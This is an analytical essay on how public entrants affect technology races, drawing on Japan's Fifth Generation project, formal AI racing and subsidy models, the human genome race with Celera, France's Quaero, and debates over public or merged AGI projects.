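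The British government decided to copy the Japanese approach instead. A committee under John Alvey, a technology director at British Telecom, recommended a national program, and the Alvey Programme began in 1983. It cost £350 million, of which the state paid £200 million and companies the rest. The whole Fifth Generation project cost less, about £208 million at JIPDEC's exchange rates.

Alvey paid for about 200 joint projects between companies and universities. Ray, who helped evaluate the program, found that it met many of its technical targets and built lasting contacts between researchers. But the evaluators were most disappointed that British companies lost market share while the program ran, and several major ones came wholly or partly under foreign ownership. The planners had expected ten years of funding, but the government paid for only five.

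In 1984, the European Community started ESPRIT, its own program of joint research in information technology. It covered chips, software, automated manufacturing and computer systems for offices and homes. Like Alvey, it supported work well short of finished products, and the companies that took part gained mostly know-how.

Ray cites one count of about 20 national programs that followed the Japanese announcement. Treleaven thinks the project's main effect abroad was to change how governments organized research. Before the 1981 conference, European companies and universities had little contact even within a single country, and almost none across borders.

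### Garvey's argument

Colin Garvey (2019) argues that these governments misunderstood what Japan was doing. In this account, the Fifth Generation was the first large national AI project free of both military influence and corporate profit motives. It was open to foreigners and aimed at public benefits, and Japan had no plans to commercialize its results. American computer experts nevertheless portrayed it as an economic threat, and politicians in several countries believed them.

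There is good evidence that the project was civilian and unusually open. ICOT published its findings, held international conferences and welcomed visitors. One visitor, Shapiro, invented a programming language there in 1982 that influenced the rest of the project. MITI also invited foreign organizations to take part, but only Japanese companies did.

Garvey's claim about profit is less convincing. ICOT itself had little interest in selling products, but a trade ministry paid for it and computer makers supplied its staff. Creative Computing (1984), a computer magazine, quoted the Japanese planners as writing that the work would give their country "bargaining power". Japan did hope to gain commercially in the long run, even though foreign experts exaggerated the danger.

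Not every official who cited the threat believed in it. Cooper thought Japan had chosen the wrong technology but still used the Japanese project to raise money. Correcting foreign officials' misunderstandings would therefore not have been enough to prevent the reaction.

### What would have happened without Japan's project

Reports from the time often treat the foreign programs simply as reactions to Japan. *Project START*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, presents MCC, Alvey and ESPRIT this way. A 1992 New York Times report, which Watkins reprints in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, was more careful. It described MCC as a response but attributed the Pentagon's program to the Japanese challenge only "in part".

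The Pentagon would probably have spent more on computing even without the Fifth Generation project. Kahn had been seeking money since 1979, and the Reagan administration was sharply increasing the defense budget. When Kahn replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the rival in his drafts, the sum he asked for hardly changed, so his plans don't seem to have depended on which country he named.

Japan still affected how Congress received the plan. Cooper linked the plan to lawmakers' fears about Japanese competition even after Kahn had rewritten it to focus on the Soviet threat. Without the Fifth Generation, Strategic Computing might have started later or received less money, but a similar program would probably still have existed.

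The case for Japanese influence is strongest for Alvey. British officials went to the 1981 conference looking for a partner and began planning a rival program when they did not find one. They had been moving toward more active support for electronics since the late 1970s, but Ray calls Alvey a direct response. The evidence is weaker for ESPRIT because European governments had already been debating such support for several years, and the timing alone cannot show how much Japan influenced the program.

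MCC's founders were worried about the Fifth Generation, but also about memory chips, where Japanese companies had already overtaken American ones. A joint chip project that MITI ran with five companies from 1976 to 1980 produced more than 1,000 patents, and by 1980 Japanese firms led the world in making the most advanced chips. Two other American programs also focused on chips and were not responses to logic programming. The Pentagon started one in 1979 and planned to spend $320.5 million on it over six years. In 1982 forty American companies set up the other, a body to fund chip research at universities.

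The strongest American reaction came after Japan had taken business from American companies. In 1987 the US government and fourteen chipmakers founded Sematech to improve American chip manufacturing. The Pentagon contributed $500 million over five years, and the companies contributed about the same amount. Until then the Reagan administration had generally refused to pay for commercial technology.

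Japan's record in memory chips made its AI plans believable. A country without that record would probably have attracted much less attention by announcing a logic computer in 1981. Foreign governments may also have given MITI too much credit for Japan's success in chips. The five companies did most of the work separately and shared fewer than a fifth of the patents. One scholar of the program thought they would probably have made the same advances without it, only later.

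Unlike the earlier chip project, the Fifth Generation had researchers from rival companies working side by side on basic questions far from the market. Britain designed Alvey along similar lines, although the Fifth Generation had not yet succeeded. The British government expected Alvey to make British companies more competitive because the chip project seemed to have done so for Japanese ones.

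## When a public entrant speeds up a race

A public entrant can speed up a technology race just by announcing a project, if its rivals believe the announcement and are alarmed by it. The Fifth Generation project had this effect.

A public entrant can also narrow the leader's margin, which leaves the leader less time for safety tests, but only if the entrant is nearly as good as the leader.

Finally, an entrant can help others catch up by publishing its methods or its model's weights. It doesn't have to be close to the lead, as long as it publishes something the other followers lack.

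### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple mathematical model of a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

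A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Teams don't care who wins when *e* is 0, but consider a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, so it can expect to get about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore has no reason to cut corners as long as

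s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

This simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, capped at 1. The table shows examples with *e* = 0.5.

| Situation | Lead the leader believes it has | Safety it chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race before the public entrant | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Entrant comes within 0.1 of the leader | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
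| Entrant is weaker than the runner-up | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Only rival is 0.6 behind, and the leader knows it | 0.6 | 1 | 0% |
| Only rival is 0.6 behind, but the leader thinks it is 0.1 behind | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |

The last row extends the model to mistaken beliefs, which Armstrong and colleagues do not consider. It shows how alarm could do harm without real competition. The leader could have been completely safe and still won, because the rival would have gained nothing by overtaking it. American officials who sincerely believed in the Japanese threat were in roughly this position.

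These percentages are not forecasts. Nobody can measure capability and safety on the same scale, so nobody can say whether a real company's lead is 0.1 or 0.6. The model is more useful for working out which entrants matter and the direction of their effect.

The model gives every team the same enmity, but in the calculation it is the follower's enmity that limits the leader's safety. A public laboratory that is 0.1 behind and doesn't much mind losing, with an enmity (*e*) of 0.2, would not cut corners unless the leader's safety rose above 0.5. Since the private runner-up already limits the leader's safety to 0.4, this laboratory changes nothing. A hostile entrant could matter even in third place. If it were 0.3 behind with an *e* of 1, the leader would have to reduce its safety from 0.4 to 0.3. A government that sees a foreign victory as a threat to national security is more likely to resemble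 the hostile entrant.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know less about each other. In these versions each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and a larger μ means that skill matters more compared with taking risks. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *e* is 0.5 and μ is 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 33% |
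| Only their own capability | 56% | 63% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% |

Adding a third team usually makes the race more dangerous in all three cases, most of all when teams know nothing about capability. The other teams then have to treat a newcomer as an equal, even if it is weak. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. At μ = 4, a third team lowers the risk from about 5% to 3%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to beat two opponents than one.

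The result that complete ignorance is safest is surprising. But *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) summarizes a later model by Emery-Xu and colleagues in which revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, unless rivalry is intense and a team that cuts corners is almost sure to win. The later result seems more relevant to today's AI companies, which aren't completely ignorant but might overestimate a state laboratory. Accurate public test results would correct that mistake, which is shown in the last row of the first table.

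### What the racing model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues assume that precautions only slow a team down. But customers may refuse to buy an unsafe product, as Jensen and colleagues note about self-driving cars. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, similarly argues that developers need some kinds of safety for their systems to work at all. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, expects government and business customers to be more cautious than consumers, who often can't judge how safe a model is. A new competitor might therefore encourage more care in the market for hospital software and less in the market for chatbots, though neither market rewards a company for preventing harm to people who aren't its customers.

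The model also has only one winner, and only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, several companies sell frontier AI models at once, and any of them could cause harm. If two developers each independently have a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is just under 10%. A third developer with the same risk raises it to about 14%. So a public entrant could add to the danger even if no other developer reacts to it, although an AI model well behind the frontier would probably carry less risk than a leading one.

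Another assumption is that teams differ only in capability. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that an AI race led by authoritarian states would be more prone to catastrophic accidents, because such governments tend to suppress dissent and hide failures. If that is right, a careful entrant that overtakes a careless leader could make the outcome safer even if the race becomes closer. But the entrant would have to take the lead, because a careful laboratory in second place still puts pressure on the careless one in first.

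The basic model also holds the teams' capabilities fixed, so it cannot show how publishing research helps followers catch up, but this effect is easy to add. If the entrant publishes a method that the leader already knew and the runner-up's capability rises by 0.1, the lead falls from 0.2 to 0.1, just as it would if a strong new rival had arrived. If the method helps both equally, the leader's safety doesn't change. A state that releases its model's weights would therefore affect the race mainly if the model were better than those followers can already download. That would be hard because the best open-weight models are already close behind the leaders.

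### Subsidies that help and subsidies that harm

Governments usually enter a race by spending money. Jensen and colleagues built a model in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance, so the strongest is the favorite but doesn't always win. Its safety is

s = AXᵅ / pᶿ

*X* is the computing power it devotes to safety, and *p* is the performance of its system. *A* is how productive safety work is, α is how quickly safety improves with more computing power, and θ is how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. *s* is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so an *s* of 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. The model also uses β, which is how quickly performance improves with computing power.

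When developers are identical, making computing power cheaper for everyone improves safety only if θ is less than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and developers respond to a price cut by doubling their spending on both safety and performance. The odds of a developer avoiding disaster rise by about 19% if θ is 0.5, but fall by about 16% if θ is 1.5, because the extra safety work then doesn't offset the risk added by more powerful systems.

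A state that funds its own developer makes computing power cheaper for only one competitor. Jensen and colleagues found that a small subsidy of this kind can reduce safety, unless θ is low, while a very large one makes a disaster extremely unlikely. With enough help, the favored developer no longer has to worry about its competitors and can put its resources into safety.

A public AI effort would probably not receive a subsidy large enough to leave companies as rich as Anthropic practically unable to compete. Under this model, a budget that brings a state laboratory close to the leaders but not past them is more dangerous than a tiny budget or an overwhelming one.

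Which developer gets the money also matters. National champion programs generally give it to a follower. Jensen and colleagues found that when θ is high, helping the weaker developer is worse for safety than helping the stronger one, because it narrows the gap between them and both cut corners. At the highest values of θ, subsidizing no one was best. Helping the follower is safer when θ is low and every developer can cause a disaster.

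A government laboratory that is more careful than the companies helps less than one would expect. In the model, subsidizing a developer that takes safety more seriously is reliably better than giving its rival the same subsidy only if the rival thinks safety is very easy and no one but the winner can cause a disaster. If the two developers are more alike, the subsidy can lead the rival to cut corners by more than the careful developer can offset.

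These results are less certain than mathematical proofs because Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for many combinations of input values and reported the patterns that held. Its developers cannot enter or leave the race, so the model can only represent a public entrant as an existing competitor that suddenly gets help. The benefit of a very large subsidy depends on developers caring only about winning. If they want powerful AI as soon as possible for its own sake, the favored developer may keep rushing even with no one close behind.

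### The Human Genome Project and Celera

The race to read human DNA offers a real test, although the public project came first and a private company entered later. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to finish by 2005. Governments paid for most of it, along with the Wellcome Trust, a British charity. In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter announced a new company, Celera, that aimed to do the same job in three years.

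The announcement alarmed the leaders of the public project well before Celera started sequencing in 1999. It "blindsided" them, according to Time's *Racing to Map Our DNA*, and they spent the summer revising their schedule. That fall they moved the completion date to 2003 and promised a rough draft by 2001. Within six months they had moved the draft deadline up again, to spring 2000, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Human Genome Project ahead of schedule*. The Wellcome Trust released £48 million for its Sanger Centre over the next twelve months, and the American government gave more than $80 million to three laboratories, according to the Sanger Centre's *UK & America accelerate Human Genome Project for year 2000* (1999).

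Some of this would have happened without Celera. The Wellcome Trust increased the Sanger Centre's share of the genome from a sixth to a third within days of Celera's launch, but the trust had already been considering the center's request to speed up, according to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*. The public laboratories had sequenced only about 10% of the genome by 1998, less than they had wanted. Robert Waterston, who ran one of the largest of these laboratories, later attributed the acceleration to both better sequencing machines and Celera, as Russo reports in *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing*.

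Celera probably had more influence on the decision to publish a draft first. The public project had been aiming for a nearly perfect sequence. *Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams 2012) describes the draft as a departure from that goal, meant to put most of the genome in the public domain as soon as possible. Better machines allowed the laboratories to go faster, but they don't explain the choice to publish an unfinished version.

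The race was also close. The two projects announced within a month of each other that they had each sequenced a billion letters of DNA, and Smaglik, in *A Billion Base Pairs, Times Two*, found it difficult to say which was ahead. Celera could follow the public project's progress online, but it published very little of its own data before 2001. The public project therefore had to choose its pace without knowing whether it was ahead, or by how much.

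### What happened to quality

Both sides published their drafts in February 2001. The public draft covered about 90% of the main, gene-bearing part of the genome, in roughly 150,000 separate pieces.

Celera also fell short of its original plan. Venter had expected to read each part of the genome ten times on average and end up with fewer than 5,000 pieces. Celera read each part about five times and combined the results with the public data, as it reported in *The sequence of the human genome* (2001). The version it used for its biological analysis had about 170,000 pieces.

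Celera stopped sequencing after it published its draft, but the public project continued and declared its work complete in April 2003, two years before the original deadline. So the race lowered quality for a while but did not prevent a good final result, partly because scientists could correct the rough draft later and its errors did little harm in the meantime. If a dangerous AI model's weights were published, its developers could not correct the copies people had already downloaded, and those copies could do serious harm.

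The Human Genome Project had no shareholders or product to sell, yet it changed its plans within months when a rival appeared. Its leaders feared that a company would control access to the genome. A state AI laboratory without customers could face similar pressure if its leaders believed that a foreign victory would be dangerous.

### What happened to openness

The leaders of the public project agreed at a 1996 meeting in Bermuda to put new sequences online every day. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea to biologists who studied a small worm and had long shared unfinished data to avoid duplicating work and catch mistakes. Daily release also made it harder to patent genes whose function nobody yet understood. In practice many laboratories were slower, and in 1997 some released data only every three months.

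Celera planned to release its data quarterly. When the public scientists objected, Venter replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never" (Kabata and Thaldar, 2023, *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*). The public project kept releasing its data nightly, so Celera could use that data while restricting access to its own.

Scientists disagree about how much this helped Celera. Waterston, Lander and Sulston, in *On the sequencing of the human genome*, point out that Celera's 2001 paper contained no version of the genome based on its own data alone. Celera had cut the public sequence into short pieces, each overlapping the next by half, and mixed them with its own. The overlaps made it easy for a computer to put the public sequence back together.

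Waterston and colleagues tested this on one finished chromosome. A computer program rebuilt half of the chromosome in stretches of at least 421,000 letters when it was given evenly overlapping pieces. That figure fell to around 2,000 when the program was given the same amount of data in randomly placed pieces. They concluded that Celera had not produced an independent sequence of the genome.

All three led laboratories in the public project, so they had an interest in this conclusion, but anyone could repeat their test. *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* (2004) later described a version that Celera's scientists had made in 2001 from the company's own data. Celera's method could therefore work without the public data, but the sequence it published in 2001 depended on that data. This is strong evidence that an open public project can help a competitor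 catch up.

Closing the public data would also have held back research. Between 2001 and 2003, Celera charged for access to about 1,700 genes that the public project hadn't yet sequenced, and companies needed a license to use them commercially. Each gene became free when the public project sequenced it, in 2002 or 2003. Williams could compare these two groups because the genes freed in 2002 had not attracted more research beforehand than those freed in 2003, and found that research on a gene increased in the year it became free. Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20% to 30%.

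Williams does not conclude that Celera was bad for science. If its entry brought the whole sequence forward by a year or two, the benefit could have outweighed the harm from its restrictions. Faster progress was mostly good in genetics, but people who worry about AI races think speed is itself part of the danger, so this history is less reassuring to them.

### The case for and against one merged project

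Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, since having fewer competitors is one way to reduce racing. In their model, the effect depends heavily on which teams merge. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and *e* is again 0.5. The leader is 0.2 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.4. If the top two teams merge and keep the leader's capability, the lead grows to 0.4 and safety rises to 0.8. If the bottom two merge and together reach 0.8, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and safety falls to 0.2. A consortium of followers could therefore make a race more dangerous, even though it reduces the number of teams.

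The most ambitious proposals would merge the leading AI developers. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly any mental task. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, expects such a program's main aim to be reaching AGI before America's adversaries. That aim would make it harder to use a larger lead to slow down.

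*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note by the research group Forethought, sets out the arguments for and against a single project. With one project, Western companies would no longer race each other. The project could combine their computing power, which might increase the American lead over China and leave more time for safety work at the most dangerous stage. It might also be easier to protect from spies, since there would be fewer systems to defend and the government would help.

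But each of these benefits could be small or even reverse. Governments can regulate several companies to limit racing between them, and competitors sometimes expose each other's safety problems. A large government project could be slow and bureaucratic. It might also alarm China, as Japan's project alarmed its rivals, and China might respond on a larger scale than they did by merging its own laboratories, trying harder to steal the model or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

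Forethought's main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor with the expertise to notice misconduct, and less reason to sell its best models to the public. A small group that controlled it might use it to seize control of the government. Rules could guard against this, but the project might become powerful enough to ignore them. Forethought thinks a merger would probably do more harm than good, but is very unsure. It also puts the chance of disaster from AI that escapes human control below 10%, lower than many researchers do. Someone who thinks that chance is much higher could accept the same arguments and still favor a merger.

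An international project could spread the power more widely. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes one modeled on Intelsat, the organization that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would run it day to day, and other countries would have real influence over only a few decisions. The Human Genome Project was somewhat similar. Two funders, one American and one British, paid for 90% of its human sequencing, and the other countries largely had to accept the funders' rules on sharing data.

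That project brought several national efforts together, but it could not stop a company outside it from starting a race. The US Department of Energy, one of its funders, considered working with Celera in 1998 but dropped the idea after the Wellcome Trust found out. A merged AI project would face the same problem unless governments also stopped everyone else from building frontier models.

Developers can also cooperate without merging. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests that they test each other's models, report accidents to each other, share computing power for safety work and agree to pause if a model passes a danger threshold. Companies worry that such agreements would break antitrust law, so Felstead wants Congress to clarify what is allowed, much as it did for joint research in 1984.

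OpenAI has made a stronger written commitment. In its charter, it promises to stop competing with a careful project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. A public laboratory could in principle be that project, which would end part of the race. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the laboratory was careful enough and close enough to AGI.

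## Quaero and whether a public rival changes private firms' conduct

A public rival that doesn't alarm private companies may still force them to improve if it treats customers better and enough of them switch. Quaero looked like a test of this because President Jacques Chirac presented it as Europe's answer to Google, whose search engine millions of Europeans used every day.

### From search engine to research grants

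Chirac and German chancellor Gerhard Schröder agreed on the project in April 2005. In a speech in Reims that August, Chirac said that Europe was competing for technological supremacy and that "it's our power that's at stake", according to The Telegraph's *Chirac backs eurocentric search engine* (2005). He also worried about American influence on French culture, and his government was already promoting an online library to rival Google's. A new state agency for industrial innovation would provide the French funding. RTFlash reported that the agency had €1 billion to commit that year and wanted projects that could win 5 to 10% of a world market.

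Thomson, a French electronics group, led the French side. Google's search engine worked mainly with text, and the French companies wanted to search sound, pictures and video as well. Their software would transcribe and translate speech, and compare shapes and colors so that a user could submit a photograph and get back similar ones. According to EUobserver's *Germany ditches France in 'Quaero' internet project*, the Germans preferred to work on text search and became interested in software that could infer from context what a user was asking for.

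This difference was the official reason for the split in December 2006, but accounts from the time give other reasons. Marketplace's *Germans quit Quaero* (2007) reported German unease about a project aimed against Google. The German economics ministry doubted that Quaero could ever challenge Google and Yahoo, according to Mail & Guardian's *Germans snub France and quit rival to Google* (2007). A blog post, *BPN 1035 EC authorises aid QUAERO* (2008), blamed the split on a clash between the project managers from Thomson and Bertelsmann, a German media company.

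Weeks before the split, the same German ministry had warned in a letter that leaving would damage the government's reputation at home and abroad. Green members of parliament quoted the letter to the government. In its reply, which appears in Deutscher Bundestag's *Aktuelle Entwicklungen des Suchmaschinenprojektes Theseus* (2007), the government denied that cooperation had ended and said the press had been wrong from the start to describe Quaero as an alternative Google. But Chirac had encouraged that description in his New Year address of 2006, when he called on France to meet the challenge of "the American giants Google and Yahoo", as EUobserver's *Chirac to compete with Google* reported.

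Germany put its money into a separate program called Theseus. In July 2007 the European Commission, which has to approve large state subsidies, allowed Germany to spend €120 million on it, according to CORDIS's *EU clears state aid for German multimedia search engine project*. Siemens, SAP and a few other large companies would get the first grants, and smaller firms would build on their results later. The European Commission (2008) approved €99 million of French aid for Quaero the following March. Quaero was to cost €199 million over five years, and companies and other partners would cover the rest.

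These sums are much smaller than the early press figures. O'Brien (2006) reported in *Europe seeks its search engine* that organizers planned to spend €1 billion to €2 billion, but that included money from companies.

*Les faux semblants de Quaero* (Ezratty, 2008), an analysis by a French technology consultant, traced where the French grants went. Two large companies, Thomson and France Télécom, received €38 million between them. Two German universities received €10.2 million, even though Germany had left the program. Only two of the program's five kinds of application were for ordinary internet users, and the others were for professionals such as broadcasters, archivists and librarians. Ezratty concluded that Quaero was really a way of distributing research grants, and that the state had been wise not to try to run an industrial project.

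Exalead, a French search company with about a hundred employees, was the partner closest to Google's business and received €9.6 million. It had a public search engine, but told Ezratty that this was almost a showcase for the software it sold to businesses. Dassault Systèmes, a French software company, bought Exalead for about €135 million in 2010, according to its announcement, *New Possibilities with Search Based Applications for Enterprise and People* (2010).

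The sale shows that Exalead had built something valuable, but Quaero may not have contributed much to it. Exalead's revenue had already tripled in 2007, to €8.3 million, before the Commission cleared the French aid. By the time Quaero ended in December 2013, it had paid for research on speech, language, music and images but had not produced a European search engine that people used instead of Google.

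### Google's response

There is no known evidence that Google changed a product, a price or a privacy rule because of Quaero. After the Commission approved the aid for Theseus, a Google spokeswoman said the company welcomed "all efforts to help democratize access to information", according to *EU authorized Germany to give $165 million for research* (2007). This is weak evidence that Google did not feel threatened, because a threatened company might have said the same in public.

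Brad Fallon, an American search consultant, said in early 2006 that Google had made multimedia search an urgent priority. Even if this was true, YouTube was a stronger reason than Quaero. It had started in 2005 and was growing quickly, and Google bought it in 2006.

Quaero was also small. Google spent $327 million on research and development in the first nine months of 2005, more than Quaero's five-year budget. The money came late too, because almost three years passed between the first announcement and the Commission's approval.

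The European Commission expected Quaero to have little effect on competitors. It approved the French aid partly because it thought that Thomson would gain no market power and that rivals would keep up their own research. European law restricts subsidies that distort competition, so a European government that subsidizes a company to put pressure on a market leader may face opposition from regulators. Those regulators might well welcome a more careful leader, but they worry about rivals losing business unfairly. A subsidized company is unlikely to make the leader more careful unless it can take some of the leader's business.

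Google did later change some of its practices in Europe, but because of competition cases rather than a public rival.

Quaero shows that announcing a public rival isn't always enough to change a company's conduct, but it is a poor test of whether a real public product could, because Google's users never had one to switch to. The human genome race is a better example, because Celera could no longer charge for a gene once the public project had released it. But this affected Celera's prices, not how carefully it worked.

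### The case for a public AI option

The best-known argument that a public AI model would improve private ones comes from Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert. Sanders and Schneier (2026) propose in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* that public institutions under democratic control build and run AI models, which people could use instead of private ones. Companies would then have to at least match the public models to win business. An essay on Schneier's website, *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, applies this argument to price, quality and ethical development. For example, a public developer might decide after public consultation whether to train on copyrighted books, and less scrupulous companies would have to compete with it.

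Sanders and Schneier prefer a public model to a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders (a different Sanders) for the government to take half the shares in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The senator wants the government to use its votes to block harmful decisions. Sanders and Schneier argue that the government would then gain when the companies grew, so it would be tempted to weaken regulation. They also argue that Norway's sovereign wealth fund has not made oil companies greener, despite its large stakes in them. A public model would avoid that conflict of interest, though officials might still want to protect a project they had paid for.

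The journalist Ezra Klein proposed a publicly controlled frontier model in a May 2026 New York Times column, according to *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026), a blog's summary of the column. Klein mainly wanted AI to provide public benefits, such as new medicines and easier access to government services. He also wanted the government to pay for better data, give universities cheaper computing power and promise to buy AI solutions to public problems. A public model could serve these purposes even if private companies ignored it.

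For a public model to make private companies safer, as Sanders and Schneier argue it would, users must also be able to switch to it, and it must be good enough for them to consider doing so. They must notice that it is safer and care about the difference.

### When users would switch

Suppose a private model is worth 100 to a user and a public one is worth 60, leaving safety aside. Both cost the same, but the public model is safer. The user will switch only if the extra safety is worth more than 40. If the public model's value rises to 80, that threshold falls to 20.

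Users differ in how much they care about safety. If the value they put on the extra safety ranges evenly from 0 to 50, the results are:

| Value of the private model | Value of the public model, before safety | Users who switch |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 or less | 0% |
| 100 | 60 | 20% |
| 100 | 80 | 60% |
| 100 | 90 | 80% |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much depends on quality. They also leave out the effort of switching. If having to move old conversations and files reduces the value of a public model from 80 to 70 for each user, the share who switch to it falls from 60% to 40%.

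The public model also has to keep improving. If it stays at 80 while the private model gains 10 each year, the share of users who would switch falls to 40% after one year, 20% after two and zero after three. A single large grant would therefore put pressure on private companies for only a short time.

Microsoft's experience in search suggests that a well-funded rival can struggle even when switching is easy. Ezratty noted in 2008 that Microsoft had spent billions of dollars on its search engine and data centers in recent years and still lost market share to Google. Users could change search engines in seconds, but most had no reason to.

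Safety is also harder to judge than search results. Users can tell when a model refuses a request or gives a wrong answer, but they can't easily tell how well its developer has protected it from theft. Published test results would help if users trusted and understood them.

Well-informed users may pay for a model that keeps their medical questions private, but they have little reason to pay for safety that mainly protects other people. Competition from a public model is therefore more likely to improve privacy and honesty than to prevent large-scale misuse.

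Sanders and Schneier's own example, the Swiss public model Apertus, has the same limits. They praise its transparency, sustainability and respect for copyright, but concede that it doesn't seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance. They say it suggests how public institutions could put pressure on companies, but they don't name a company that has changed because of it.

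### How a company might respond

Suppose the private company in the example has 1,000 users, earns $20 from each, and would have to spend $8,000 to match the public model's safety. If the public model is worth 60, the company stands to lose 200 users and the $4,000 they bring in, so it won't spend the money. If the public model is worth 80, it stands to lose 600 users and $12,000, so it will.

Once the company has matched the public model's safety, everyone stays with the company because its model is better in other ways. The public model has no users and earns nothing, but it has made 1,000 people safer. A finance ministry that judged it by market share would call it a failure and might close it, and the company could then drop the extra precautions.

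The company could also respond by making its model more capable instead of safer. If it raised the value of its model from 100 to 120, it would lose only 200 users to a public model worth 80. This would be cheaper than matching the public model's safety as long as the improvement cost less than $4,000. The public model would then speed up the race without making the company more careful.

A company might also let its most cautious users leave. In the example with a public model worth 60, the 200 users who leave are those who care most about safety. The remaining users value the extra safety at 20 on average, down from 25 before the others left, so the company has less reason to provide it. People who switch would be safer, but everyone else might face a greater risk.

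### What economists expect from a public competitor

Economists use the term "mixed oligopoly" for a market in which a public firm competes with a few profit-seeking ones. The standard models deal with price rather than safety. They assume the public firm tries to maximize the total benefit to society, defined as buyers' gains plus firms' profits.

Suppose the price of an AI subscription is 100 minus the number sold, and each subscription costs a private firm 20 to provide. Without competitors, the firm maximizes its profit by selling 40 subscriptions at a price of 60. A public firm then enters, and each firm chooses how much to sell while taking the other's choice as given. The public firm keeps selling until the price falls to its own cost per subscription.

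| Public firm's cost per subscription | Price | Sold by the public firm | Sold by the company | Buyers' gain | Buyers' gain plus profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No public firm | 60 | 0 | 40 | 800 | 2,400 |
| 30 | 30 | 60 | 10 | 2,450 | 2,550 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 1,800 | 2,200 |
| 60 or more | 60 | 0 | 40 | 800 | 2,400 |

The public firm never makes a profit, but it can still cut the price sharply. A public firm with costs of 30 increases the total benefit to society. One with costs of 40 helps buyers but reduces the total benefit, because it replaces subscriptions that the private company could have provided at lower cost. If the public firm's costs are 60 or more, it has no effect on the private company.

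A lower price could also weaken the company's reasons to be careful. Before the public firm arrives, the company earns 40 on each subscription, so a scandal that drives away ten customers costs it 400. Once the public firm, whose costs are 40 per subscription, brings the price down to 40, the company earns 20 on each, so the same scandal costs it only 200.

But the company's total profit falls from 1,600 to 400. If the next model would cost 1,000 to train, the company could no longer pay for it out of one period's profit and might slow down. This effect would probably be weaker for today's leading AI companies, which also raise money from investors who expect much larger profits later.

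### Cost, staff and political control

The argument for a public option depends on the government's ability to build a good model, which critics doubt. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market group, argues in *The government has no business in AI*, a response to Klein, that a government model would be obsolete before it was finished. It cites the failed launch of Healthcare.gov, the federal health insurance website, and the billions of dollars the American tax agency needed to update its computers. It also expects politicians to choose data center sites to please voters and donors, and to add requirements, such as union labor, that would raise costs.

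An earlier essay on Schneier's website, *Build AI by the People, for the People*, offers a partial reply. The government could buy or rent the computing it needed, without making chips or owning data centers, and control only the model. This would avoid most of the arguments over where to build, but it would not make a frontier model cheap. The essay put the computing cost of one training run at more than $100 million, and OpenAI's total spending on computing for research in 2024 was about fifty times that.

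The essay also accepts that a public model might be worse and improve more slowly, but argues that wider access would still make it worthwhile. That may be true for people who could not otherwise afford AI. However, it doesn't support the claim that a public model would push private companies to behave better, because a company has little reason to change in response to a model its customers don't want.

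Staff may be harder to find than computers. In a 2024 report, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, hoped that the government could hire "more affordable mission-driven staff". Drawing on experience of both government supercomputing and the AI industry, Lockwood responds in *A critique of the call for public AI* that no such people exist in AI. Lockwood thinks the government would need to offer competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers to keep experts.

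The Vanderbilt report also argued that contractors would charge less and deliver on time if they knew the government could do the work itself. Lockwood doubts this, because projects that build the first machine of its kind are often late for technical reasons, whoever runs them. AI companies also already compete fiercely with one another, so one more competitor might not add much pressure. If the government is demanding, companies might even prefer to serve other customers.

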